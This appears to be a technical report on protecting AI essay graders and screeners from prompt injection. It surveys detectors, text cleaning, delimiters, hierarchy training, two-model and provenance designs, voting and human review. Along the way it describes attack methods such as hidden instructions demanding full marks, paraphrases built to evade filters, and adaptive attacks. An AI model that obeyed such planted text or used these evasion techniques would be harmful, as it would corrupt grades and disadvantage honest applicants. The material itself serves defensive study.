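| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
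|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at finding attacks that failed, while the other three were better at finding attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise a blatant injection and so refuse it, while a subtler one may leave a weaker trace of recognition and still steer the reply. An operator who looked only at the overall figures for Gemma would choose PIShield (0.935) over Attention Tracker (0.707), even though Attention Tracker was better at finding the attacks that succeeded.

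Other work they cite also separates the presence of an injection from its effect. In BASIS, by Qin and colleagues, a detector trained to find injections did so perfectly on six models, but reached an AUROC of only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A detector trained directly on successful attacks reached 0.953. Dong and colleagues examined 634 cases in which their exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly identified the risk but took no defensive action.

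The pattern in the table may partly reflect how Gupta and Tembey built their set of attacks. To get more successes, they replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, all of which added a statement presenting the planted instruction as authoritative. The strengthened versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a method could have scored well there by reacting to the added statement. But only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen were strengthened versions, and the methods divided the same way. Gupta and Tembey also adapted several methods to a common format, which may have changed how well they work, and they set no alarm threshold, so the study gives operators no false-alarm rate to plan with.

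None of the tasks involved grading, and the attacks were planted instructions rather than planted claims. A grader also has to pay close attention to every essay, including honest ones. Before relying on such a signal, the college would have to test it on its own grader, using essays whose grades are known to have changed when planted text was added. If the signal proved reliable, the college could use it to select the few essays worth grading many times.

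## Keeping submitted text from being read as instructions

The college could avoid much of this measuring if its grader never followed an instruction in an essay. No current method guarantees that, but several make the grader less likely to follow one. A builder can clean the text before the model receives it, mark it as data in the prompt, and use a model trained not to follow instructions in the data. Cleaning and marking need only ordinary software, but training requires access to the model's parameters, which usually only the supplier has for commercial models.

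### Passing on only what a reader would see

Hidden text can influence a judge only if the extraction software passes it on. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes an open-source tool that removes hidden text from HTML résumés. The tool keeps what a browser would display and drops hidden elements, comments, document properties and scripts. It then deletes invisible characters such as zero-width spaces, which an author can insert within a word to stop a filter from recognising it. It also replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", which looks like a Latin "a" but has a different character code.

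This cleaning works with any model and takes about 0.15 milliseconds per short document. It removes hidden text regardless of its meaning, including lists of skills, like those Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés, and demands for full marks.

PDFs are harder, and ResumeShield does not yet handle them. The college could convert each page to an image and use character-recognition software to extract the text, so that the judge receives only what is on the visible page. But such software makes mistakes and may pick up pale or tiny letters that a person would overlook. Deleting all invisible text from the PDF instead could remove the whole text of a scanned essay, because a scan often consists of a picture with an invisible layer of machine-readable text.

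Removing or replacing characters can also damage honest work. Persian and several Indian languages use zero-width characters in ordinary spelling, and replacing every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would make a Russian quotation unreadable. A safer rule would change letters only in words that mix alphabets. ResumeShield's detector already flags such words.

The college should keep a record of what it removes. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the software had removed a hidden instruction or an honest paragraph. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of both the original file and the cleaned text. The proposal also includes a separate report of anything suspicious found during cleaning. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check which file the agency received and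 which text the model read.

### Marking the essay as data

This cleaning does not remove instructions written in plain view. The usual next step is to put the essay between delimiters and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside them. ResumeShield calls this a fence. It first deletes any copies of the delimiters from the résumé, so that an applicant cannot close the fence early and add text that appears to come from the operator. The delimiters and the warning add about 55 tokens to the prompt.

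Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, can extend the marking to the whole text, for example by putting a special character between words, so that every part of the essay shows where it came from. Another method, the sandwich defence, repeats the operator's instructions after the essay.

All of these methods show the model where the essay came from, but none forces it to act on that information. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested marking alone as a baseline for a different defence. They trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to follow instructions, put special tokens around the instructions and the data, and explained in the prompt which was which. Planted instructions still succeeded in 14.7% of cases on one public test set and 45.6% on another. These small models had no safety training, so the figures do not predict how a current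 commercial model would behave.

Reminders in the prompt may add little for stronger models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (*IH-Challenge*, 2026) tried several additions to OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, including the sandwich defence and a system prompt that explained which instructions take priority. Most of them made the model more resistant. After the researchers trained the model to resist, the same additions gained little, and some made it both less resistant and less capable. The college should therefore test its grader with and without each reminder instead of adding them all.

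### What ResumeShield's zero means

The results for ResumeShield seem much more favourable to fences. Barach tested it on 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained a planted instruction. The instructions appeared in nine ways, such as in white text, in a comment or in plain view, with eight résumés for each. Half of the instructions used well-known wording. The other half were paraphrases designed to get past the tool's own filter, which removes phrases that look like instructions. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with different parts of the defence switched on, and which of the 72 attacks account for each figure.

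| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Which attacks these were |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | All 72 |
| Wording filter only | 61.1% | 36 paraphrases, and 8 familiar phrases disguised with invisible or look-alike characters |
| Removal of hidden text only | 33.3% | 24 in plain view or disguised with such characters |
| All filters, no fence | 16.7% | The 12 paraphrases among those 24 |
| Fence only | 0% | None |
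| Filters and fence | 0% | None |

The screener in this test was a short program, not a language model. Barach wrote it to follow instructions outside the fence and never those inside it, so it would have produced the same zero for any set of résumés. The result therefore doesn't show that a fence is all an operator needs.

The other percentages also follow from the design. Removing hidden text blocks six of the nine ways of planting an instruction, and the filters then catch the half of the remaining attacks that use familiar wording. That leaves 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the attacks, or 16.7%. The figure would have been higher if more of the test résumés had contained visible, paraphrased instructions.

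Barach describes the simulation as the study's main weakness and expects a fence to work only partly on real models, but still maintains that separation will work better than filtering. The experiment does not establish this. Suppose a real model follows a share f of the instructions inside the fence. The fence alone then beats the filters only if f is below 16.7%. At the 45.6% that Zverev and colleagues measured on one of their test sets, the filters would work better. Using both would let through about f/6, or 7.6% in this example, if the model follows the instructions that survive filtering as often as the others. It therefore makes sense to use both and measure f on the real grader.

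Barach's definition of a successful attack is worth adopting because it depends on the outcome, not on how many instructions a detector finds. An attack succeeds if the screener obeys the instruction, if the score rises more than 10 points out of 100 above the clean résumé's score, or if the verdict improves to the most favourable class. In a ranking, the margin should be smaller, since a few points may be enough to reach the shortlist.

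ResumeShield's detector found 68 of the 72 planted instructions, and the four it missed were all paraphrases in plain view. It found every hidden instruction, regardless of wording, because invisible text in a résumé is suspicious in itself. Applicants face what Barach calls the concealment dilemma, since hiding an instruction makes it easier for software to find, while leaving it visible risks a person reading it.

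The dilemma disappears if the college's staff never open the essays, because a visible instruction then carries no risk for the applicant. The detector raised no false alarms, but only 32 of the résumés were clean, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. If 1% of applicants planted instructions, that rate would produce about nine false alarms for every correct one, which is a good reason to send flagged files to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

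### Training a model to rank its instructions

Marking off submitted text would work better if the model had been trained not to follow instructions inside the marks. In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced the instruction hierarchy, a rule for resolving conflicts between instructions from different sources. In its current form, system messages from the model's supplier take priority, followed by messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, and finally the results of tools such as web search.

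Guo and colleagues define the rule in terms of sets of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the i-th source, counting from the most trusted. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The model thus follows a less trusted instruction only if it can do so without breaking a more trusted one.

This creates a problem for judges. Suppose the college instructs the model only to give between 0 and 4 points for evidence. A planted demand for 4 points doesn't conflict with that, so on a literal reading of the rule the model should comply. The college should say in its own message that only the rubric determines the grade and that nothing in the essay counts as an instruction. A planted demand then conflicts with a more trusted instruction, so under the rule the model should ignore it.

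The college also has to put the essay in the right kind of message. If it pastes the essay into the user message together with its own request, both have the same rank in the hierarchy. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, tested commercial models using a dummy tool that only returned the untrusted text. The college could deliver its essays the same way. This is the main way a customer without access to a model's parameters can benefit from the supplier's training.

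To train GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues used a second model as the attacker. It wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when its answer obeyed the more trusted instruction. The tasks, such as never revealing a certain number, were simple enough for an ordinary program to mark, so GPT-5-Mini had no language-model judge to exploit. The training also included harmless requests that only looked forbidden. When the researchers left these out, the model refused too many legitimate requests. A grader would fail in the same way if it refused an honest essay because it quotes an instruction.

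On average over 16 tests, the share of cases in which the model held firm rose from 84.1% to 94.1% after training. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bonus for success and no limit on revising their attacks. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one (52 compared with 33). The training made the model's answers to ordinary questions slightly worse: they beat those of OpenAI's older o1 in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

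OpenAI has since applied this kind of training on a much larger scale. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned by playing against a group of defending models. It could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480.

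These figures come from tests of whether planted text can make an agent do something the user did not ask for, not whether it can gain an essay a point. OpenAI also used GPT-Red for both training and internal tests, so a different kind of attacker might do better. The Wharton grading study is closer to the college's situation, but it tested older models.

### Training a model to ignore one part of its input

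Operators who run an open-weight model can also do the training themselves. StruQ gives untrusted text its own type of message. The application decides what goes into that message, and the program that assembles the prompt prevents the text from starting a message of another type. The model then has to learn what the separate message means, and *SecAlign* (2024) introduced a way to teach it using pairs of good and bad answers.

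Chen and colleagues explain the procedure. A training program takes an ordinary task, such as writing a recipe for a dish named in the data, and adds an unrelated question to the data, such as one about the history of yoga. The preferred answer, y_w, is the recipe. The rejected answer, y_l, is about yoga. For the combined input x, the training minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)]).

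Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. The value falls when the model becomes more likely than before to write the recipe and less likely to write about yoga.

When Chen and colleagues tested the original version of SecAlign on a larger model, they found that it could teach the model to ignore whatever instruction came last, because its training examples always placed the added question at the end of the data. In an ordinary request to an agent, the last instruction is often the user's. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model completed 59.8% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, before SecAlign training and only 6.2% after it. Chen and colleagues' revised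 method, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the added questions at the beginning of the data and has the model write its own example answers instead of copying those of an older model. After this training, the Llama model completed 84.5% of the tasks.

The next table shows how often planted instructions succeeded. In SEP, the planted text is a harmless, unrelated instruction in a document, and an attack counts as successful if any of six versions works. In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the planted text is meant to make an agent take a harmful action.

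| Model | SEP (%) | AgentDojo (%) | InjecAgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 99.7 | 14.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meta-SecAlign | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 52.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

GPT-5 almost never took the harmful action in the agent tests, but it followed the harmless instruction in more than half of the SEP cases. This may be because suppliers have concentrated on preventing harmful actions. The test designs may also explain part of the difference, because the agent tests repeated the user's request after the untrusted text and SEP counted the best of six attempts. The comparison between suppliers is also rough, because commercial services may add other defences. Even so, a model's success rate on agent tests is a poor guide to whether it will follow an instruction in an essay.

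A grader also has to understand instructions that it should not follow. An essay about a high street may well tell the council to close the road, and the grader must treat that as part of the argument. Meta-SecAlign seems to help with this. Chen and colleagues asked the Llama model to rewrite imperative sentences without carrying them out, and its success rate rose from 19.8% to 78.9% with Meta-SecAlign.

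Defences generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. On the same 208 tasks, Chen and colleagues' fixed attacks succeeded against the trained Llama model in 0.5% of cases, while attacks optimised against that model succeeded in 47.1%. The optimisation used the model's internal calculations, which an applicant could not obtain for a commercial model. But Chen and colleagues have released their trained model publicly, so if the college used it unchanged, an applicant with enough computing power could run the same optimisation.

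The training took seven hours on eight high-end graphics processors for the Llama model and half an hour for a version with 8 billion parameters. A large organisation could afford this, but the college would probably find it easier to use a commercial model and send the essays as tool results.

### Building the origin of each word into the model

In StruQ and SecAlign, a word starts out with the same embedding, or list of numbers, whether it appears in the essay or the rubric, so the model has to work out from the surrounding markers which text it belongs to. ASIDE changes the embedding itself. Software that knows where each token came from rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, turning each successive pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a), and leaves the instructions as they are. An applicant can still type a fake delimiter, but the software rotates its embeddings too because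 it is part of the submitted text.

Zverev and colleagues then trained the modified models on ordinary examples of instructions and answers, without any attacks. On the first test set, planted instructions succeeded 4.9% of the time on average, down from 14.7% with the delimiters and explanatory prompt described earlier. On the second, the average fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The reduction varied widely between models. On the second test set, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

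A further experiment supports the view that the rotation itself is responsible. When Zverev and colleagues gave the planted words the embeddings of instructions instead of data, the model followed them almost twice as often, although the text was the same. It is not surprising that some injections still succeed, because the rotation reliably marks where a word came from, but the model still has to learn from training what to do with that information.

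An operator can use ASIDE only with a model whose code and parameters they can change. The published tests cover small models and single requests, not long conversations. Grading an essay is a single request, so the lack of tests on long conversations matters less to the college than to someone building an agent. Combining ASIDE with the kind of training on attacks used in Meta-SecAlign seems promising because the two methods address different parts of the problem.

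### What perfect separation would leave in place

A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would not follow planted instructions, but planted claims could still influence it, because a grader is supposed to take an essay's claims into account. If an applicant described an invented survey in an ordinary paragraph, the cleaning software would keep the paragraph because a reader can see it. The model would correctly treat the paragraph as data and might still award extra points for evidence.

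Passing on only visible text removes hidden claims, but an applicant can still put the same claims in visible text. ResumeShield does not cover visible false claims because Barach regards them as a problem of truthfulness. To deal with them, the college has to check the claims against information from outside the essay or limit what a single grade can decide.

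## Limiting what one manipulated judgement can decide

A builder who has cleaned the essays, marked them as data and chosen a resistant model should still expect planted text to change some verdicts. The pipeline around the judge determines how much harm each wrong verdict does. Most work on limiting that harm concerns agents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. It describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees, all of which make the agent less flexible. Applied to a judge, such designs prevent unauthorised actions but not most false verdicts.

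### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Suppose the college uses an agent to shortlist ten scholarship applicants and email them interview invitations. This agent needs access to email, so the college can't withhold it, as it could from a grader. The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the college's request and can use tools, but it never reads the essays. Those go to a reading model, which has no tools. An ordinary program stores the reading model's answers under names such as "score 17", and the planning model can refer to an answer by its name without seeing it.

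The planning model might write this plan:

1. Ask the reading model to score each essay from 0 to 10.
2. Sort the applicants by score and keep the first ten.
3. Look up their addresses in the college's database and send the standard invitation.

Essay 17 deserves 5 points, but it contains two planted instructions, one to forward all the files to an outside address and one to award 10 points. The first fails because the reading model can't send email and the essay can't add a step to the plan. The second may work. If it does, the program takes only steps the college had authorised, storing a 10 for applicant 17, sorting the list and sending the invitation, but an honest applicant loses a place.

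*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, also concludes that the split stops injected tool calls but not injected content in a value the plan uses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that these values may determine which branch of a plan the program follows, so an attacker can do some damage without making the program depart from the plan.

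Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this weakness in one of their designs for résumé screening. A separate model scores each résumé, so a malicious résumé can raise its own rank but can't change anyone else's score. They note that an applicant could also raise their rank by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. That comparison is too generous to the design, because an applicant who plants an instruction to give a high score doesn't need the real qualifications, or the lies that the employer might later disprove, that a good-looking résumé has to contain.

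### Tracking where each value came from

A second approach labels every piece of data with its origin. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that does this. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from a mixture is untrusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data. If a program combines x and y, then

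writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

The rubric has the label {college}, essay 17 has the label {applicant 17}, and the resulting score has the label {college, applicant 17}. Before each consequential action, the program checks the labels against a policy. A policy might allow an email to contain untrusted text but require that only trusted data determine who receives it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains a related system, CaMeL, which combines the two-model split with labels that record where a value came from and who may read it.

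The labels don't show which score on the shortlist is false, because every score depends on an applicant's essay. A policy that requires trusted recipients would block all ten invitations, and one that makes an exception for scores would let the false 10 through. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang and Li, 2026) compares the actual source of each value with the source the user's request authorised. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent still completed 76% of its tasks. But this check would miss the false score, because it comes from essay 17, the source the college authorised.

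Labels can also get lost when a program makes a decision. If the college's code checks whether a score is at least 6 and then writes "admit", that word comes from the code. A system that passes labels on only when data is copied or combined would treat the word as trusted, although the applicant's text determined it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that labels which follow data but not such decisions are insufficient for some plans.

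Tracking the branches as well is safer, but the agent completes fewer ordinary tasks. In the agent tests by Choi and colleagues, the two-model split reduced the success rate of forged records from 49.1% to 25.0%. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks branches, stopped all of them, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.

Agents similarly completed fewer tasks under policies in the tests of FIDES. Averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o completed about 84% of its tasks without policies and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with policies, and its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. With policies in force, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks, after inspecting the apparent successes by hand and excluding some, including attacks that altered text without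 changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Excluding these is reasonable for an agent, but a test of a judge would have to count them, because an undeserved score may be all the attacker wants.

### Passing on only numbers and fixed choices

Costa and colleagues suggest an exception for answers that can carry little information. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy could let it guide an action even if it came from untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that Costa and colleagues did not use this exception in their evaluation. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues developed and tested a similar idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025). Their reading model may pass on only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain an instruction.

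In the shopping test, the reading model scored each product review for relevance and for how strongly it supported the product. The planning model received only the median scores and the number of reviews. Planted instructions steered the unprotected agent away from the right product in 31.7% of cases, but never succeeded against the protected agent, which shopped about as well as it had without protection. For a bug-fixing agent, protection cut the attack success rate from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%, because the agent no longer received the written bug report.

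This restriction does little for a judge that already returns a score or a label. An admission decision, for example, is a single bit, and the applicant only needs to change that bit. Jacob and colleagues list misinformation and deception among the things their method does not prevent.

Their bug-fixing agent includes a judge that can do only limited harm. A model that never sees the bug report writes three repair plans, and a judge that has seen the report returns only the number of the best plan. A manipulated judge could choose the worst plan but could not add a malicious fourth. The college could use the same idea to choose among three acceptable feedback letters, but not to decide admissions.

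### Extracting facts and deciding by a fixed rule

The college can make manipulation harder by asking the model for narrow facts instead of a grade. For résumés, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest fixed fields, such as years of experience and level of education, that a program can use to compute the ranking. For the essay, the model could report how many sources the applicant names, whether the essay gives any figures and whether it discusses an objection. A fixed rule would then turn these answers into points for evidence.

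This design gives the model no field for praise, and a demand for full marks works only if it makes the model give specific false answers. Those answers are easier to check than a grade. If the model reports four named sources and the essay contains one, an examiner can see the mistake without judging the essay's quality.

The design assumes that the chosen facts capture what the college values and that the model extracts them correctly. An applicant who is one point short needs the model to give only one false answer. An applicant who invents a survey may not need an extraction error at all, because the essay does name a source. Checklists made some decision models in Subramanian's comparison less resistant, so the college has to test the new questions too.

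A fixed rule also gives no credit for a good argument its designers didn't foresee. Once applicants know that named sources earn points, some will add irrelevant ones. Bicakci describes this risk for grant applications as a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people aim for it, and so proposes keeping the rubric confidential. A confidential rubric makes it harder for honest applicants to know what the college expects.

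### Checking decisive facts against outside records

To catch an invented fact, the college needs a record that the applicant couldn't have written. The list of possible writers in FIDES can test for this, because a record is independent only if the applicant isn't on its list. A university's register of degrees passes this test, but a certificate that the applicant uploaded does not. A web search result is weak evidence that a survey exists, since the applicant can publish a page about it. Even if the survey is real, somebody has to read it to check whether it supports the essay's claim.

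Only decisive facts, those whose removal would change the result, need this check. With a pass mark of 6, a survey is decisive if an essay scores 7 points and 2 of them depend on the survey, but not if the essay scores 9 and only 1 does. For the scholarship, the college can check the top ten applicants, remove anyone whose claims fail, and check the next in line. With two facts per applicant and 15 minutes per fact, checking ten applicants takes five hours, whereas checking 1,000 would take 500 hours.

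This procedure finds applicants who rose undeservedly, but not honest applicants whom a manipulated judge pushed down the list. Many claims, such as that an argument is convincing, also can't be checked against an outside record. If a school doesn't reply to an enquiry, the college should treat the claim as unconfirmed, not false, or it will penalise applicants for their school's delay.

### Judging sources separately

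Some decisions depend on many documents by different authors. If one model reads all the reviews of a kettle together, an instruction planted in one review can make it disregard the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend having a model process each review separately and then combining the results, so that a manipulated review affects only its own result.

The effect of one manipulated score depends on how the program combines the scores. Suppose nine reviews deserve scores of 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and planted text raises one of the 3s to 10. The mean rises from 3.7 to 4.4, but the median stays at 4. If the attacker controls fewer than half of the scores, the median can move only within the range of the other scores.

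This protection works only if the attacker can't write most of the documents. A seller who posts a dozen fake reviews can defeat it, so the shop also needs to confirm that reviewers bought the product. Reading each document separately also prevents the model from detecting that two contradict each other or that five are nearly identical.

If the college divides an essay into nine paragraphs and grades each one separately, the same applicant has still written all nine and can put an injection in five of them as easily as in one. Five manipulated grades are enough to control the median. Separate judging can help protect an applicant's own grade from manipulation only if the college adds text by other authors, such as a reference that a teacher sends directly. The college should still grade each applicant in a separate request, so that one applicant's essay can't affect another's grade.

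### When several judges vote

The college could also have three models grade the same essay and follow the majority. If each fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

At p = 5%, this is 0.7%. But if the same planted text fools all three judges whenever it fools one, the majority is wrong in 5% of cases, and the college has paid for two extra judges for no benefit.

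Real judges fall between these extremes. If each judge is wrong with probability p and the correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. With that correlation and p = 5%, two judges are both wrong in 2.9% of cases. Two wrong votes out of three decide the result, so the majority is wrong at least that often, which is about four times the rate for independent judges.

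In their actual votes, the three judges were right about 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because those models shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with each other.

Larger panels don't necessarily solve this. A common estimate of how many independent votes k judges are worth is

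k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

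Voting can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of independent votes does not predict the majority's accuracy.

All three studies measured ordinary mistakes, not responses to planted text. Errors caused by planted text might be less correlated, since the judges in Subramanian's comparison differed greatly in resistance. But adding weak judges to a strong one can make the verdict easier to manipulate. His note reversed 0.4% of correct verdicts for Claude Opus 5.5, 40.4% for Clef-flash and 49.0% for Mercury-Decide. If these reversals were independent, a majority of the three would reverse in about 20% of the cases that all three had judged correctly, so the college would do much better with Opus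 alone. Before relying on a vote, the college should test every judge on the same essays with the same planted texts and count how often the majority verdict changes.

### Sending close cases to review

A small shift can change a verdict only if the decision margin is small, so the college could send close cases to a stronger model or an examiner. Subramanian tested this by having Jev or pplx-decider judge every item and sending the least confident verdicts to Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, sending 17% of the items to Opus was enough to match Opus's own accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, accuracy reached only 92.3% even when 60% of the items were sent, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone.

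On items with no planted text, Jev's stated probabilities matched its real accuracy better than any other judge's in the comparison, yet the planted note reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts. A judge whose probabilities are reliable on honest text can still become confidently wrong when somebody manipulates it.

In the earlier example with a pass mark of 70, a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, reviewing every score from 67 to 73 would cover about 21% of honest cases. If planted text adds 3 points, every essay that passes because of it scores between 70 and 73, so the college reviews them all. If the text adds 10 points, about seven in ten of the essays that pass because of it score above 73, and nobody reviews them. The college should also review a random sample of essays that score above 73. A 5% sample would catch only one in twenty of the manipulated essays in that range, but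 it would show whether the problem is common.

### What human reviewers add

Human review helps only if reviewers are prepared to disagree with the model. In an experiment the University of Washington described in November 2025, 528 people each saw groups of five candidates across 16 jobs and chose three from each group to interview. Four were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate lacked the qualifications. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI recommended candidates of only one race, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time.

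The experiment tested racial bias rather than planted text, and its participants were recruited from an online platform. Because four candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the biased advice without choosing a worse candidate. The 90% is therefore more relevant to close cases, where an examiner has no strong reason to prefer either verdict and the machine's grade can decide the outcome. It does not estimate how often an examiner would approve a poor essay.

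Professional experience may not prevent this. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI could still default to accepting its advice, even when it was inconsistent. In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test for unconscious attitudes. Nobody has shown that a similar exercise would help reviewers notice planted text.

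The information that reviewers receive can mislead them too. In Choi and colleagues' tests, an automated checker referred 14 of 108 forged-record attacks to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. When the forged inspection record deceived the three coding assistants, they still asked the user to approve the change, but their explanations made it look safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

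The college can avoid some of these problems by having examiners grade the visible page before they see the machine's grade or reasons. Then neither hidden text nor the machine's verdict can influence them. Participants in the Washington experiment chose evenly when they had no recommendations, which supports grading in this order. An invented survey could still fool an examiner who doesn't look it up. Blind grading also takes time. Reviewing 21% of 10,000 essays at ten minutes each would take 350 hours.

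Reviewers who are looking for manipulation need to see acceptances as well as rejections. The university's account mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. That protects applicants from unfair rejections, but if planted text succeeds, the tool recommends the applicant, and a person may never check the file.

If an applicant appeals, the college also has to show how it reached the decision. Bicakci's proposal for grant agencies leaves the final decision to a human panel. It also uses protected hardware to produce a signed record of the model, rubric, input and output. This record can prove which process ran, but not that the judgement was right.

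The table matches each design to the threat it addresses and the main threat it leaves.

| Design | Threat it addresses | Threat it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate planning and reading models | Planted instructions that add an action | A false score used in a permitted step |
| Labels that track where data came from | Untrusted data that controls a protected action | A false score, if the policy accepts scores based on submitted text |
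| Only numbers and fixed choices between models | Instructions that spread from one model to the next | A wrong number or choice |
| Fact extraction and a fixed rule | Praise and demands for a high overall grade | False facts, and essays written to suit the rule |
| Checks against outside records | Invented qualifications and sources | Claims that no independent record covers |
| Separate judging of sources, combined by median | One document that distorts the reading of the others | An attacker who writes half or more of the documents |
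| A vote among several judges | Text that fools only one of them | Text that fools most of them |
| Review of close cases | Small shifts near the threshold | Large shifts that carry a case past the review range |
| Human grading without sight of the machine's verdict | Hidden text and undue trust in the machine | Visible lies, tired reviewers and cases nobody selects for review |
| Signed record of the evaluation | Later changes to the grade, or use of the wrong model or rubric | A manipulated grade from the correct process |
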